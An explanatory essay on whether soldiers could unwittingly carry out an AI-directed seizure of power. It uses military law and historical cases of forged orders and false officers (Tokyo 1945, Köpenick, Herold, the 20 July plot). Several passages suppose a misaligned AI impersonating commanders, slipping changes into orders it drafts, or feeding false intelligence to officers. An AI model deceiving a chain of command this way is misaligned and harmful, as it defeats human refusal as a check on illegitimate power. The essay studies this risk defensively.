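# Could soldiers carry out an AI's orders without knowing it?

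## Why would soldiers' refusal stop a seizure of power, and when would it fail?

A coup is an abrupt and illegal seizure of a state's government, usually by part of its own armed forces or by a sitting leader who overrides the limits on their power. Whoever attempts one needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out decrees, and a public that goes along. If soldiers refuse, the attempt may collapse. People now make a similar argument about artificial intelligence, that if an AI system, or a person using one, tried to take over a country whose army was still human, the soldiers could refuse to help.

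Soldiers can refuse to help seize power only if they know that their orders serve that end. A soldier who believes that a forged order came from his colonel, or that his roadblock is there to catch smugglers, sees no reason to refuse and may take part in a coup in good faith. This is unwitting execution, which means carrying out an order without knowing its true source or purpose.

### The refusal argument

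According to the refusal argument, soldiers limit who can seize power because their cooperation is needed and they can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a full version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies AI strategy. They observe that even dictators rely on others. Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, so power stays spread across many people. Sufficiently advanced AI would remove this limit. Robots and drones that fully replaced soldiers could obey one person, who would no longer have to persuade anybody.

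Davidson and his co-authors use the argument to explain why automating an army is dangerous, but they don't claim that a human army would always prevent someone from seizing power with an AI. They count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, long before anyone could have replaced the soldiers. In one of their scenarios, the army is still largely human but has come to depend on an AI system for strategic advice. Conspirators hack the system and use it to tell all personnel that a coup already has broad support in the military, and nobody in the ranks seriously opposes the coup.

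The same reasoning appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always required. Claude should refuse to help with one, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This is meant to preserve the check that human refusal provided after machines have taken over the work. But the document covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, the constitution does not govern the version of Claude deployed to the US military.

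Both statements of the argument depend on people recognizing that what they are asked to do is illegitimate. Anthropic writes that seizures of power fail "when enough people refuse to go along with clearly illegitimate actions", and Forethought writes of government employees who can refuse "orders they perceive as illegitimate". The objection is that soldiers may not recognize that their orders are illegitimate. Anthropic accepts a similar limit for Claude, whose constitution absolutely prohibits helping a group seize illegitimate control of a society, but only where Claude knows that an action falls under the prohibition or thinks it quite likely. Anthropic concedes that Claude could contribute to such an outcome unknowingly without breaking the rule.

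### From an order to a refusal

An order is illegitimate if its apparent issuer did not give it, had no authority to give it, or gave it for a concealed unlawful purpose. For refusal to stop such an order, four things have to happen:

1. **Recognition:** the soldier sees that the order is illegitimate.
2. **Willingness:** he would rather refuse than obey.
3. **Ability:** he has the time and the means to refuse, at a price he can bear.
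4. **Numbers:** enough others do the same.

The evidence that soldiers would be willing to refuse is fairly encouraging, at least for established democracies. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes American military personnel as strongly opposed to breaking the law, loyal to the Constitution, and confident that their colleagues feel the same way. *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* (Maurer, 2026) revisits a late-1970s survey of more than 700 paratroopers. Those most committed to the institution were the most likely to endorse obeying legal orders, even immoral ones, but they did not endorse obeying "definite illegal orders" such as participation in war crimes. Survey answers are weaker evidence than a record of what soldiers did, and this finding covers only orders that were clearly illegal.

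Soldiers' ability to refuse is more doubtful. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, a soldier must obey an order immediately unless it states or implies that he may wait. Refusing as a group is mutiny, punishable by death, if the group intends to usurp or override lawful military authority. Soldiers who have correctly identified a coup have no such intent, but those who are unsure would be taking a serious risk by acting on their reading of events.

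Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority of soldiers can win. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the rest to do. A tenth of an army can therefore prevail over a much larger part that would prefer the old government, if the soldiers in that larger part cannot tell what the others want. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. So to stop a coup, either the units sent to carry it out must refuse, or other units must leave their barracks to oppose them.

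The objection from deception is only that soldiers may not recognize an illegitimate order. It applies even if they are brave and law-abiding and would act together if they understood, so evidence of their loyalty, however good, does not answer it. A loyal soldier who mistakes a false order for a real one will carry it out more reliably than a disloyal soldier would. Suppose nine in ten soldiers would refuse an order they knew to be illegitimate, but only one in twenty recognizes that this order is. Fewer than one in twenty will refuse, and even if every soldier who recognized the order refused it, the share would rise only to one in twenty.

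False news about what other units are doing, as in Forethought's scenario of the hacked advice system, is a different sort of lie. It can work even on soldiers who know that a coup is under way, because it changes their estimate of how many others would refuse. A deceiver might use both kinds of lie, but a soldier who thinks he is directing traffic has no reason to wonder how many of his comrades would refuse.

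### How orders travel, and what the recipient owes them

Orders pass down through an army along a line of superiors and subordinates called the chain of command. A president or defence minister sets a task, a general's headquarters turns it into a plan, and each commander below turns his part of the plan into narrower orders for the units under him, until a sergeant tells eight soldiers to stand at a crossroads. A commander is the officer with legal authority over a unit. His staff gather information, work out plans and write orders for him, but the authority remains his.

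Hardly anyone who carries out a large operation hears the order from the person who decided on it. At the court-martial of Michael New, who had refused to wear United Nations insignia on a mission to Macedonia, lawyers questioned a colonel who was due to sit in judgment and had sent one of his own captains on the same mission. The opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces quotes his answer. He said that the mission had come down from corps headquarters, and "I fill squares based on the taskings." He added that he did not get into that conversation. His attitude is not sinister, because an army could not function if every colonel reopened his corps commander's decisions.

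US law supports the colonel's attitude. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints the main texts. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, an order to perform a military duty is inferred to be lawful, and subordinates disobey it at their own risk. This inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. In *United States v. Hayes* (2025), the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals repeated the inference and the requirement that an order have a valid military purpose. As long as an order is understandable, its form and the way it reached the soldier do not matter. Under the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, subordinates have no duty to screen orders for questionable points of legality and may presume that their superiors issued them lawfully unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary.

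The penalties also favour obedience. A soldier who wilfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful command in time of war can be sentenced to death under the United States Code's *Willfully disobeying superior commissioned officer* (2024). At other times, the maximum penalty is five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge.

A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence under Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d) to any offence he committed by obeying, unless he knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. An order that such a person would know to be unlawful is called manifestly unlawful. Once an accused soldier has properly raised the defence, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces (2010) restated in a case about the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib. The defence failed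 most famously for Lieutenant William Calley, who said he had orders to kill the inhabitants of My Lai in Vietnam. The appeal court held that a person of any level of intelligence should have realized that such an order was illegal.

International law has a similar rule with a narrower scope. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, orders do not relieve anyone of responsibility for a crime within the court's jurisdiction. The exception, reproduced in Public.Law's *Superior orders and prescription of law*, applies only if three conditions all hold: the person was legally obliged to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. According to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*, one camp in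 the negotiations wanted no such defence, and the court first engaged with it in three pages of its Al Hassan judgment. A coup as such is not among the court's crimes, so Article 33 would matter only if the soldiers' acts amounted to something like a war crime.

Both rules depend on whether the illegality is visible. They work well for the massacre of villagers, because the act itself is plainly a crime and no story about its purpose could make it innocent. But an order to close a bridge to traffic until noon looks the same whether the reason is a flood, an exercise or a plan to keep a parliament from meeting. A person of ordinary sense who correctly judged everything he could see would find nothing wrong with it. *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion* (Vallini, 2026), a study of obedience in international criminal law, separates mistakes of fact from mistakes of law among the grounds on which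 an order can excuse the person who obeys it. A soldier who closes the bridge without knowing of the plan makes a mistake of fact, which more instruction in the law of armed conflict would not correct.

The law does take hidden purposes into account. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, disobeying an order whose sole object is some private end is not punishable as wilful disobedience. In *United States v. Noyd* (1969), in a passage reprinted by the Orders Project, a military appeals court observed that an order "apparently valid on its face" may be illegal because it originates in a superior's unlawful command. If the bridge order served only a general's bid for power, a soldier who refused it would have a good defence in court, but he would need facts that he does not have at the bridge. A prudent soldier with only a vague suspicion will obey, because he faces prison if he refuses and is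 wrong, while the law will probably excuse him if he obeys an illegal order in good faith.

Even violent acts can fall into the grey area. Maurer, who received military orders before he advised on them as a lawyer, says that US military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order and no criminal penalty for merely failing to disobey one. His example is a drone operator ordered to fire on a boat that allegedly carries drugs. The United States conducted at least 35 such strikes in 2025, and he says most expert commentators thought them illegal. Yet the order comes through the chain of command, relates to a military mission and infringes none of the operator's own rights, so nothing in the Manual's description would mark it as unlawful. Maurer guesses from experience that soldiers are least likely to question an order when the task is routine and the order comes from someone much more senior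 whom they trust, though he says nobody has studied this. If he is right, a successful forgery could meet all these conditions, because it would appear to come from a real commander with the necessary rank and reputation and could ask for something routine.

### Three places for an AI behind an order

A deceptive order may originate with a human conspirator who uses an obedient AI system, or with a misaligned AI, which is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic lists AI with such goals or values among the biggest risk factors for a global catastrophe, and acknowledges that its own current models may have flawed values without being aware of it. Forethought describes a mixed case, in which someone stages a coup with an AI that only seems loyal and later loses power to it. People also dispute whether a misaligned AI would need human soldiers at all. The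 soldier at the crossroads can't tell these cases apart, because in each one he gets the order from his sergeant.

The AI's role in the order matters more. It may have *impersonated* a commander by producing a message or voice that passes for his. Because no commander has decided anything, the order is illegitimate whatever it directs, and soldiers owe it no obedience. A reliable check on where the order came from would expose the impersonation.

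An AI may also have drafted an order that a commander then read and signed. Staff officers have always written orders for their commanders, and an order is no less legitimate because an AI drafted it. US courts require a general order to result from the personal decision of someone entitled to issue it, but once he has made that decision, another person may sign for him. Lesser orders can be binding with even less involvement by a commander. In *United States v. Ranney* (2009), a base had automatically revoked a man's driving privileges when he was arrested for drunk driving, without the responsible officer's knowledge. The court held that the revocation was not a superior officer's personal command, yet it supported a conviction for failing to obey an order. (A later decision overruled *Ranney* on other grounds.) The danger is that an AI's draft may contain something the commander did not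 notice and would not have chosen. Checking where the order came from would not reveal this, because it did come from him.

Finally, an AI may have *advised* a commander who then decided for himself and issued the order in his own words. How far officers defer to such advice is an empirical question. Suppose a misaligned AI falsely reported a plot against the government, and the commander sent troops to arrest the supposed plotters. His order would be legitimate by the definition given earlier, because he gave it himself, within his authority, and for a purpose he would have stated to anyone who asked. If his soldiers checked the order for forgery, excess of authority or a hidden motive on his part, they would find none.

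## Have soldiers obeyed forged orders and false officers before?

Soldiers have several times obeyed people who had no authority over them. In Tokyo in 1945, a group of officers used a murdered general's stamp to send guardsmen to seal off the emperor's palace. In Germany, two men dressed as captains, one in 1906 and one in 1945, gathered soldiers by the roadside and led them away. Enough is known about all three cases to examine what the soldiers took as proof of authority, what they could have checked, and how the deception ended.

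### The Kyūjō incident

On 14 August 1945 the Japanese government made its final decision to surrender, and Emperor Hirohito recorded a speech announcing it for broadcast at noon the next day. Major Kenji Hatanaka, an officer at the army ministry, wanted the war to go on. He and a few fellow officers planned to occupy the Imperial Palace, isolate the emperor and find the recording before it was broadcast. Hatanaka hoped that the rest of the army would rise up once it saw that he held the palace.

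Hatanaka tried honest persuasion first. He asked General Shizuichi Tanaka, who commanded the army in the Tokyo region, to join him, and Tanaka told him to go home. After one in the morning, he and his companions asked Lieutenant General Takeshi Mori, whose First Imperial Guards Division protected the palace. Mori also refused, and Hatanaka killed him. Up to this point, the events support the refusal argument, because the two commanders whose help the plotters most needed knew what Hatanaka was asking of them and refused.

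The plotters had also drafted a false order, Imperial Guards Division Strategic Order No. 584, to greatly strengthen the force holding the palace and have it "protect" the emperor. Hatanaka put Mori's official stamp on it, and Mori was dead and could not disown it. In Japan such a stamp serves as a signature, and this one was genuine, so an officer who examined the order closely would have become more confident in it.

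Hatanaka told a different lie to Colonel Toyojirō Haga, whose regiment was already on duty inside the grounds. He said that the war minister, the chief of the general staff, Tanaka and Mori all supported the plan. In Time magazine's account, the story was that senior commanders had ordered the palace sealed, and the guards complied because they believed that a wider revolt had begun and that Tanaka's troops were coming to join it. In either version, Haga probably knew that something was irregular but, like the troops in Forethought's scenario of the hacked advice system, was wrong about who supported it. The lie was easy to check, because Mori was still alive when Hatanaka first told it and Tanaka would have denied his part to anyone who telephoned, though the rebels later cut nearly all the palace's telephone lines. Some time before five in the morning, Haga learned that the army was not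 behind the plot and ordered Hatanaka off the grounds.

Soldiers lower in the ranks knew nothing at all. Hisao Hara, then a 24-year-old in the Fourth Guards Infantry Regiment, recalls the night in *「終戦の詔勅」録音盤事件の一部* (roughly, "Part of the affair of the surrender recording"). After dark, the men were ordered to put on their best uniforms, which guardsmen kept for palace duty. They thought this meant they might die, so they tidied their belongings and left their small change in a box. Some thought the Americans were landing on the coast, and others that the regiment was going to attack the emperor's senior statesmen. The second guess was close to the truth, since another party of rebels went out that night to kill the prime minister, but in Hara's account nobody stayed behind because of it.

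Hara's company commander sent him with two men to Iwaida Bridge, by the palace, and told him to let nobody across. He was to refuse even officers of the Guards Division, though politely. He had the two men load five live rounds each and stood guard until morning without knowing why the bridge had to be closed. At about five he turned back a man who wanted to cross so that he could bow towards the palace. At about eight a runner called the sentries in. The company commander explained that he had thought the division commander ordered the operation, but had since learned that the division commander had been assassinated. Hara didn't learn of the plan to stop the broadcast until that evening.

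This is an almost pure case of unwitting execution. Everything Hara could see was real. His company commander was genuine, the uniform was the right one for the place, and guarding the palace was his division's ordinary work. The order had been forged several levels above him, and if he had asked the captain about it, the captain would have vouched for it in good faith. The instruction to stop Guards officers also kept out some of the people most likely to bring news of Mori's death. Hara would not have found it odd that he didn't know the purpose of the order. In his testimony, *湘桂撤退作戦殿軍のしんがり*, Oshima, an infantryman who fought in southern China, says he learned the purpose of his own campaign about thirty years after he came home, from old comrades and from helping to compile a unit history.

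Hara thinks his company was resting outside the police headquarters near the palace at around midnight, though he isn't sure of the hour. Mori died after one, so if Hara is right, the company had set out before anyone could have stamped Order No. 584. In that case, some earlier instruction had brought it to the palace, and the forged order can only have affected what it did on arrival.

The Japan Times' *Generals foiled Aug. 15 palace coup* (2005) reports that a dozen officers attempted the coup and nearly 1,000 soldiers occupied the grounds for six hours from 2 a.m. A figure of 18,000 "rebels" also circulates. It is in the range of a whole division's strength, so it may include everyone under Mori's command. The lower figure may leave out men like Hara on the approaches, because his company commander told him that two regiments had closed all the gates while men from two others searched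 for the recording. The word "rebels" is more misleading than the number, because it groups soldiers like Hara, who stood on a bridge on his captain's orders, with Hatanaka and the other conspirators, who were only about a dozen officers.

Tanaka ended it. HistoryNet describes him rushing to the palace and exposing Mori's supposed orders as fraudulent. *Long Range Controls*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that September held by Papers Past, relays an account from the Tokyo newspaper Mainichi in which he arrived at four and wore the leaders down over three hours. Other accounts have him arriving at dawn. None of them describes a guardsman spotting the forgery for himself. The guards learned the truth from Tanaka, a general from outside the division whom the plotters had failed to win over, and they accepted it much as they had accepted the lie, because of his rank. The war minister, General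 Korechika Anami, could have given a genuine order, and HistoryNet suggests that things might have gone differently had he fully supported the plot.

The next day, at Atsugi airfield southwest of Tokyo, a naval unit made the opposite mistake and treated a genuine decision as a fraud. After the emperor announced the surrender on the radio in his own voice, Captain Yasuna Kozono of the 302nd Air Group told his men that advisers had deceived the emperor into surrendering. *A Divine Nation Does Not Surrender!*, an article from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, recounts that Kozono offered to let anyone go home and that all of his men, about 1,000, stayed. An admiral visited him but did not change his mind. By 20 August a relapse of malaria had put Kozono out of action, and two of his officers went to see Prince Takamatsu, the emperor's brother. The prince told them that the emperor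 did want to surrender and suggested they ask him in person if they still had doubts. That persuaded the senior officers, but about 80 younger airmen took 34 aircraft and flew off to continue the war.

Kozono was hardly a typical sceptic, since surrender contradicted his whole idea of Japan and gave him strong reasons to believe what he did. Still, an army that teaches its soldiers to suspect deception should expect some of them to doubt true orders, especially unwelcome ones. Confirmation from the top was available at Atsugi from the start, but it convinced the doubters only when it came from a person they trusted.

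### The captain of Köpenick

Wilhelm Voigt was a 57-year-old shoemaker with a long criminal record, and the Berlin police had recently expelled him from the city. On 16 October 1906 he put on a Prussian Guards captain's uniform assembled from second-hand parts and stopped four grenadiers and a sergeant on their way back to barracks. He had no stamp or document, but he told them to come with him, and they did. He soon sent the sergeant to report to his superiors, picked up six more soldiers at a shooting range, and took the ten men by train to Köpenick, east of Berlin.

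There the soldiers occupied the town hall and guarded the exits while Voigt arrested the mayor and the treasurer for corruption. He took just over 4,002 marks from the treasury and left a receipt signed with the name of one of his former prison wardens. Then he had some of the grenadiers escort the two officials to Berlin, told the rest to stay in place for half an hour, and disappeared with the money.

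Voigt faked only his appearance and manner. The soldiers could have asked which regiment he belonged to or whether he had written orders, but each would have had to challenge a captain to his face. The sergeant was best placed to do so, but Voigt had sent him away. When the mayor asked for a warrant, Voigt, by one contemporary account, pointed to the soldiers' bayonets and said that these were his authority. The soldiers had obeyed him because of his uniform, and their obedience now served as his credentials with everyone else. Like the rebels at the palace, he could still be stopped by someone outside who knew the truth, and he told the local police to hold up telephone calls to Berlin for an hour.

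Nobody exposed him during the deception, which ended when he chose to leave. The police caught him ten days later only because a former cellmate who knew of his plans informed on him, hoping for a reward. A court sentenced him to four years in prison, and Kaiser Wilhelm II pardoned him in 1908.

Voigt's orders were easy to obey. He asked the soldiers to board a train, stand at a door and escort two officials, and none of this would have looked criminal to a soldier who took him for a captain. British newspapers at the time put the soldiers' obedience down to the German worship of uniforms, which would mean the case reveals little about other armies. Prussian habits may well have helped Voigt, but a private in another army who mistook an impostor for an officer would also find little in such orders to make him doubt it.

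### Willi Herold

What Willi Herold did in April 1945 is strong evidence that a false officer can get soldiers to commit murder as well as guard a door. Soldiers who have gone along with a captain they had never met may still obey when he tells them to shoot unarmed people.

Herold was a 19-year-old lance corporal in the German paratroops who lost his unit during the retreat from the Netherlands. In an abandoned car he found the uniform of a decorated air force captain. A major at a checkpoint believed he was a captain and put four soldiers under his command, and others joined as he travelled. Europe Remembers' *Five Groningen resistants executed in Leer* puts his following at about thirty stragglers, while other accounts describe a core of a dozen men and about sixty more who came and went. He said he had personal authority from Hitler, according to *Der Hauptmann von Muffrika*, a 1996 documentary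 based on eyewitnesses and archives. He reportedly had to identify himself only twice while posing as a captain.

On about 11 April he reached Aschendorfermoor, a penal camp for German prisoners in the Emsland, near the Dutch border. One of the camp's supervisors asked him to judge a group of thirty recaptured escapees, and Herold had five of them shot. Friedrich Hansen, an official in the justice administration, then intervened and told him to get permission from the head of the camps first. Hansen questioned whether a captain could have prisoners executed, but it seems not to have occurred to him that Herold might not be a captain. When the head of the camps did not give permission, Herold went to a local Nazi party leader, who brought in the Gestapo, and the Gestapo approved the executions. As a result of Hansen's check, the impostor now had approval from real authorities.

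The killing went on for days. Koers (2019), in *Wer von uns erinnert sich nicht mehr jener langen Leidenszüge*, a municipal history of the region's camps, counts 172 victims between 12 and 19 April, and another 23 prisoners who died when British aircraft bombed the camp on 19 April. Together they make 195, the number of dead in the cemetery. Remembering My Soldiers' *Papenburg* gives the same total for the cemetery but divides it into about 150 shot and about 50 killed in air raids, and the documentary gives a figure of at least 125 victims. Nobody seems to know exactly how many of the dead were killed by Herold and how many by the bombs, and Koers's figure is the most precise available. Herold and his men then moved on to the town of Leer, where on 25 April he gave five Dutch resistance members a ten-minute trial in the garden of an inn. His men made them dig their own graves and then killed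 them.

The soldiers who shot these prisoners were mistaken about Herold's rank, but they could see what they were doing. Herold did not have to hide what he was ordering, although the order would have been manifestly unlawful even from a real captain.

But Herold's men may already have been willing to kill, and a false captain may have given them little more than an occasion and an excuse. Some were prisoners he had taken out of the camp to serve as his bodyguards, and they had every reason to please him. The camp's own staff had brought him the first victims, and the state was already killing prisoners on a vast scale under genuine orders. In 1946 a British court tried twelve others along with Herold and sentenced six of them to death, so it did not regard them as innocent men who had been deceived. The case refutes the idea that deceived soldiers will always refuse to commit atrocities,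 but it is much weaker evidence about soldiers with the scruples of the American paratroopers in Maurer's article.

In the 2017 feature film about Herold, the military police raid his hotel, demand his papers and find that he is a private, as Olmsted recounts in *Review of the 2017 German Film The Captain*. In reality, military police arrested him in the last days of April and he confessed, but he was released. Europe Remembers calls the release a mistake amid Germany's collapse, while in another account a naval judge and an admiral arranged it. In May the British navy arrested him for stealing a loaf of bread, and investigators found out who he was only later. He was guillotined in November of the following year, aged 21.

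### What the cases show about frequency

Three cases can't show how often soldiers obey the false orders they receive. Thirty cases found in the same way would not be much better, because the way such events become known affects which ones we find.

The famous cases may make soldiers look more gullible than they are, because failed attempts attract little attention and nearly all the cases we hear about are ones in which somebody obeyed. Voigt is famous because his soldiers obeyed him and he then robbed a town hall. If the sergeant had asked for written orders and marched him to the guardroom, the incident might have been recorded only in a logbook.

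A second distortion works in the other direction, because a deception has to be discovered to be recorded, and dramatic failures are the ones that reliably are. The Kyūjō incident and Operation Valkyrie, the German officers' plot of July 1944, both failed. A forged order that achieved some small purpose, such as moving a truck or getting a prisoner released, may never have been noticed. Large successes can disappear too, because victorious conspirators control the archives and can declare that their orders were valid all along.

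The effect can be large. Suppose that half of all false orders achieve their purpose, and that historians hear of one failure in five but only one success in fifty. Out of 1,000 attempts, they would know of 100 failures and 10 successes, and would conclude that false orders work about one time in eleven. If the unrecorded cases were mostly impostors whom sentries had turned away, the known cases would instead make false orders look far more effective than they are. Nobody knows which distortion is larger, so we can't tell whether the record overstates or understates how often false orders work.

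The cases show that a forged order can pass through an elite division and reach sentries who have no means of doubting it, and that a man with no documents can command soldiers for an afternoon. One sound example is enough to establish each possibility, and Hara's testimony is particularly valuable because he was one of the people deceived and describes what he knew at each hour. The cases are a poorer guide to how deceptions usually end. The Tokyo deception was exposed from outside the deceived unit, but this may not be typical, since the night would be much less famous if a suspicious clerk had stopped Order No. 584 at division headquarters.

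Past frequency would be an uncertain guide to AI-made orders in any case, because the old methods were difficult and put these men at great personal risk. Hatanaka had to get into a general's office and kill him to use his stamp. Voigt and Herold had to stand in front of armed men and keep their nerve, which an AI system could not do because it has no body. Order No. 584 is closer to what an AI system could attempt, since soldiers acted on it without meeting the people who wrote it. If forging a commander's order became easy and could be done from a distance, people might try it far more often than they did in 1906 or 1945. Even with a complete record of those years, no one could tell how many of the new attempts would succeed.

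## What do coup leaders tell the troops they send?

A conspirator who already commands troops can give them a real order and lie only about its purpose, so he doesn't need to forge anything. A suspicious soldier who checks where the order came from will learn that it did come from his superior.

German officers tried to overthrow the Nazi government on 20 July 1944 by deceiving troops loyal to Adolf Hitler. They told the troops that the country faced a revolt and sent them to seal off his ministries and arrest his secret police. The conspirators' false announcement survives, and so do reports by three of the officers who received their orders.

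### An approved plan and its secret orders

The conspirators meant to use the Replacement Army, the part of the German army stationed at home. Its commander, Colonel General Friedrich Fromm, worked in the Bendlerblock, a complex of army offices in Berlin. One of his subordinates, General Friedrich Olbricht, opposed the regime. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) describes how Olbricht's office drew up a plan, codenamed Valkyrie, to mobilise reinforcements quickly after the heavy losses of the winter of 1941–42. Olbricht then widened it to cover unrest inside Germany, such as a rising by prisoners of war, and Hitler approved it. Another conspirator, Henning von Tresckow, added rapid reaction units in 1943, and the army formally issued the plan on 31 July that year.

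Every Friday, the commanders of Germany's seventeen military districts reported the strength and readiness of their Valkyrie units to Olbricht's staff. The official plan contained nothing disloyal, and the commanders saw the reports as routine paperwork, but the reports gave the conspirators an up-to-date count of the troops they could call out.

The secret part was a set of further orders, written mainly by Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg and his brother Berthold. The conspirators would send them to the districts by teleprinter once the codeword had brought the troops out. The first, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group*, announced that Hitler was dead and that an "unscrupulous clique of party leaders without frontline service" was trying to seize power. It said the government had therefore declared martial law and given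 executive power to Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben, who signed as commander-in-chief of the armed forces. Witzleben was on the reserve list and held no such post, but the conspirators hoped that soldiers would still respect his name.

This story gave the army a reason to arrest Nazi officials, and it appealed to front-line soldiers' resentment of party men who had stayed at home. It also discredited in advance the people most likely to contradict it, because soldiers who believed that party leaders were traitors would have reason to doubt their assurances that Hitler was alive.

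The later orders were harder to reconcile with the story. The second message directed troops to occupy telephone exchanges and transmitters, arrest regional party leaders and senior officers of the SS (the party's armed organisation), and take over the concentration camps. It ended by telling commanders to make the public aware of the break with "the despotic methods of those previously in power". Officers avenging Hitler were unlikely to write that. A commander who read that far carefully could have worked out that the senders opposed the whole regime, but his troops might already have been in the streets.

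The conspirators lied because they did not think an honest request would work. Soldiers had sworn personal loyalty to Hitler, and the conspirators concluded that the army would not move against him while he lived. Heinemann (2020), in *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs*, explains that Hitler had to be dead and that the SS or the party had to seem responsible, at least for a while. Only a handful of people in the Bendlerblock knew the truth. The rest of the staff were to believe that they were putting down a revolt by part of the Nazi apparatus. The conspirators thus accepted the central claim of the refusal argument, that soldiers who understood a coup would refuse to join it.

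### The alert that became an exercise

The conspirators first tried to carry out the plan on 15 July. Stauffenberg, by now Fromm's chief of staff, had taken a bomb to a meeting with Hitler, and his colleagues in Berlin sent out the alert that morning so that troops would be ready when Hitler died. Historians have never fully settled why Stauffenberg did not set off the bomb, but his decision meant that the troops were preparing for an emergency that did not exist.

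Olbricht's group passed the alert off as an exercise, though only with difficulty, according to Heinemann. Fromm furiously reprimanded Olbricht but did nothing more. The excuse was plausible because a real exercise would also have begun with an unexplained alert.

They could not easily use it twice, so when Stauffenberg flew to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia again on 20 July, his colleagues did not dare to alert the troops before the bomb went off. It exploded at about 12:40 p.m. and injured Hitler only slightly. Heinemann dates the first preparatory orders to two o'clock, while the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944* puts the start of the operation at around four. Either way, the troops had lost their planned head start. At about five, the radio began reporting that Hitler had survived.

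Fromm already knew that Hitler was alive, because he had telephoned Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel at Hitler's headquarters. When Stauffenberg returned and told him that Hitler was dead, Fromm refused to take part and declared Stauffenberg under arrest. Stauffenberg, Olbricht and a third officer, Colonel Albrecht Mertz von Quirnheim, arrested Fromm instead, shut him in his office and went on sending orders in his name. Recipients had good reason to accept the orders, because Fromm was entitled to activate Valkyrie and they came from his own headquarters. Even Hitler's staff believed for a long time that Fromm was behind them. In Tokyo a year later, plotters used General Mori's stamp for the same purpose after his death.

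### Major Remer's battalion

The most important unit in Berlin was the guard battalion under Major Otto Ernst Remer, a decorated officer with a reputation as a fanatical Nazi. General Paul von Hase, the city commandant, belonged to the conspiracy and knew of Remer's reputation. Hase still considered him safe because he thought Remer would follow orders as long as he believed what he was told about the situation.

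Two days later, Remer wrote a report of what he had been told. The West German government published it in *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli*, along with a report by a company commander, Lieutenant Schlee (Remer and Schlee, 1954). Hase told Remer that Hitler had had an accident, that executive power had passed to the army and that unrest was likely. He ordered Remer to close off the government quarter with three companies and let nobody through, not even generals or ministers. Remer passed the lie on in good faith when he briefed his officers and told them to explain the situation frankly to their men. His troops completed the cordon by 6:30 p.m., and he reported this to Hase.

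By his own account, Remer had been uneasy from the start. Nobody had mentioned who would succeed Hitler, and nobody had shown him a written order. He told his adjutant that something was wrong, and the adjutant asked whether it was a military coup. A lieutenant colonel sent by the commandant's office to help told Remer not to think of him as a spy. Remer had not suspected him of spying until then. Back at Hase's headquarters, he overheard that a different unit would now arrest Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. He also had orders to make the cordon especially strong around one block of buildings, and he discovered on his rounds that it housed the SD, the intelligence service of the SS.

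He finished the cordon despite all this. He changed his mind because of Hans Hagen, a lieutenant who worked for Goebbels in civilian life and happened to be at the barracks that afternoon to give the battalion's sergeants a political lecture. Hagen (1955), in *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli*, gives two reasons for his suspicion. The announcement that "the Wehrmacht" had taken over the government named no leader, which struck him as contrary to Nazi principles. He also thought he had seen Walther von Brauchitsch, a retired field marshal, driving through Berlin in full uniform as he was on his way to the lecture. By October he was calling this man the "supposed" Brauchitsch, so one of the clues that helped defeat the coup may have been a mistaken sighting.

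Hagen asked Remer to release him from his orders and lend him a motorcycle. Meanwhile, Remer was to carry on as instructed to avoid suspicion. By his own reckoning, Hagen reached Goebbels at 5:25. Goebbels knew about the bomb but not about the troops. When he said this was impossible, Hagen pointed out that a company of the battalion was driving past outside. Hagen then sent word to Remer to come at once. If Remer did not appear within twenty minutes, Hagen would assume that the plotters were holding him and have the SS storm the commandant's headquarters.

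Remer asked Hase for permission to go. Hase told him to stay where he was, but Remer went anyway. Goebbels assured him that Hitler was unhurt, but in Heinemann's account Remer still had doubts, and Goebbels put through a call to Hitler's headquarters. Hitler asked Remer whether he recognised his voice. Remer, who had received a medal from Hitler in person the year before, said he did. At about seven o'clock, Hitler placed him under his direct command and ordered him to crush all resistance.

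The call worked because it bypassed Hase, who would have given Remer the same answer however often Remer asked him to confirm the order. Hagen's action had helped to save the government he served and had earned him a promotion, but he still felt that he had to justify going behind Hase's back. He wrote that he was making his report partly against himself, because as a soldier he had acted contrary to orders.

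Remer's new authority was no easier for others to check than Hase's had been. Remer's adjutant told the commander of a nearby armoured unit that Remer was acting on Hitler's personal order. The commander was not impressed. A colonel had just told him that the unit answered only to General Heinz Guderian and that anyone who disobeyed would be shot. Remer did not know which side Guderian was on and had to send an officer to find out. The unit turned out to be loyal to Hitler, as Remer was.

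### Who stopped obeying, and when

Jander thinks the conspirators relied too heavily on the formula "Orders = Obedience". It worked well enough with the guard battalion, whose companies took up their positions as instructed, but failed with more senior officers and headquarters staff, who had other sources of news.

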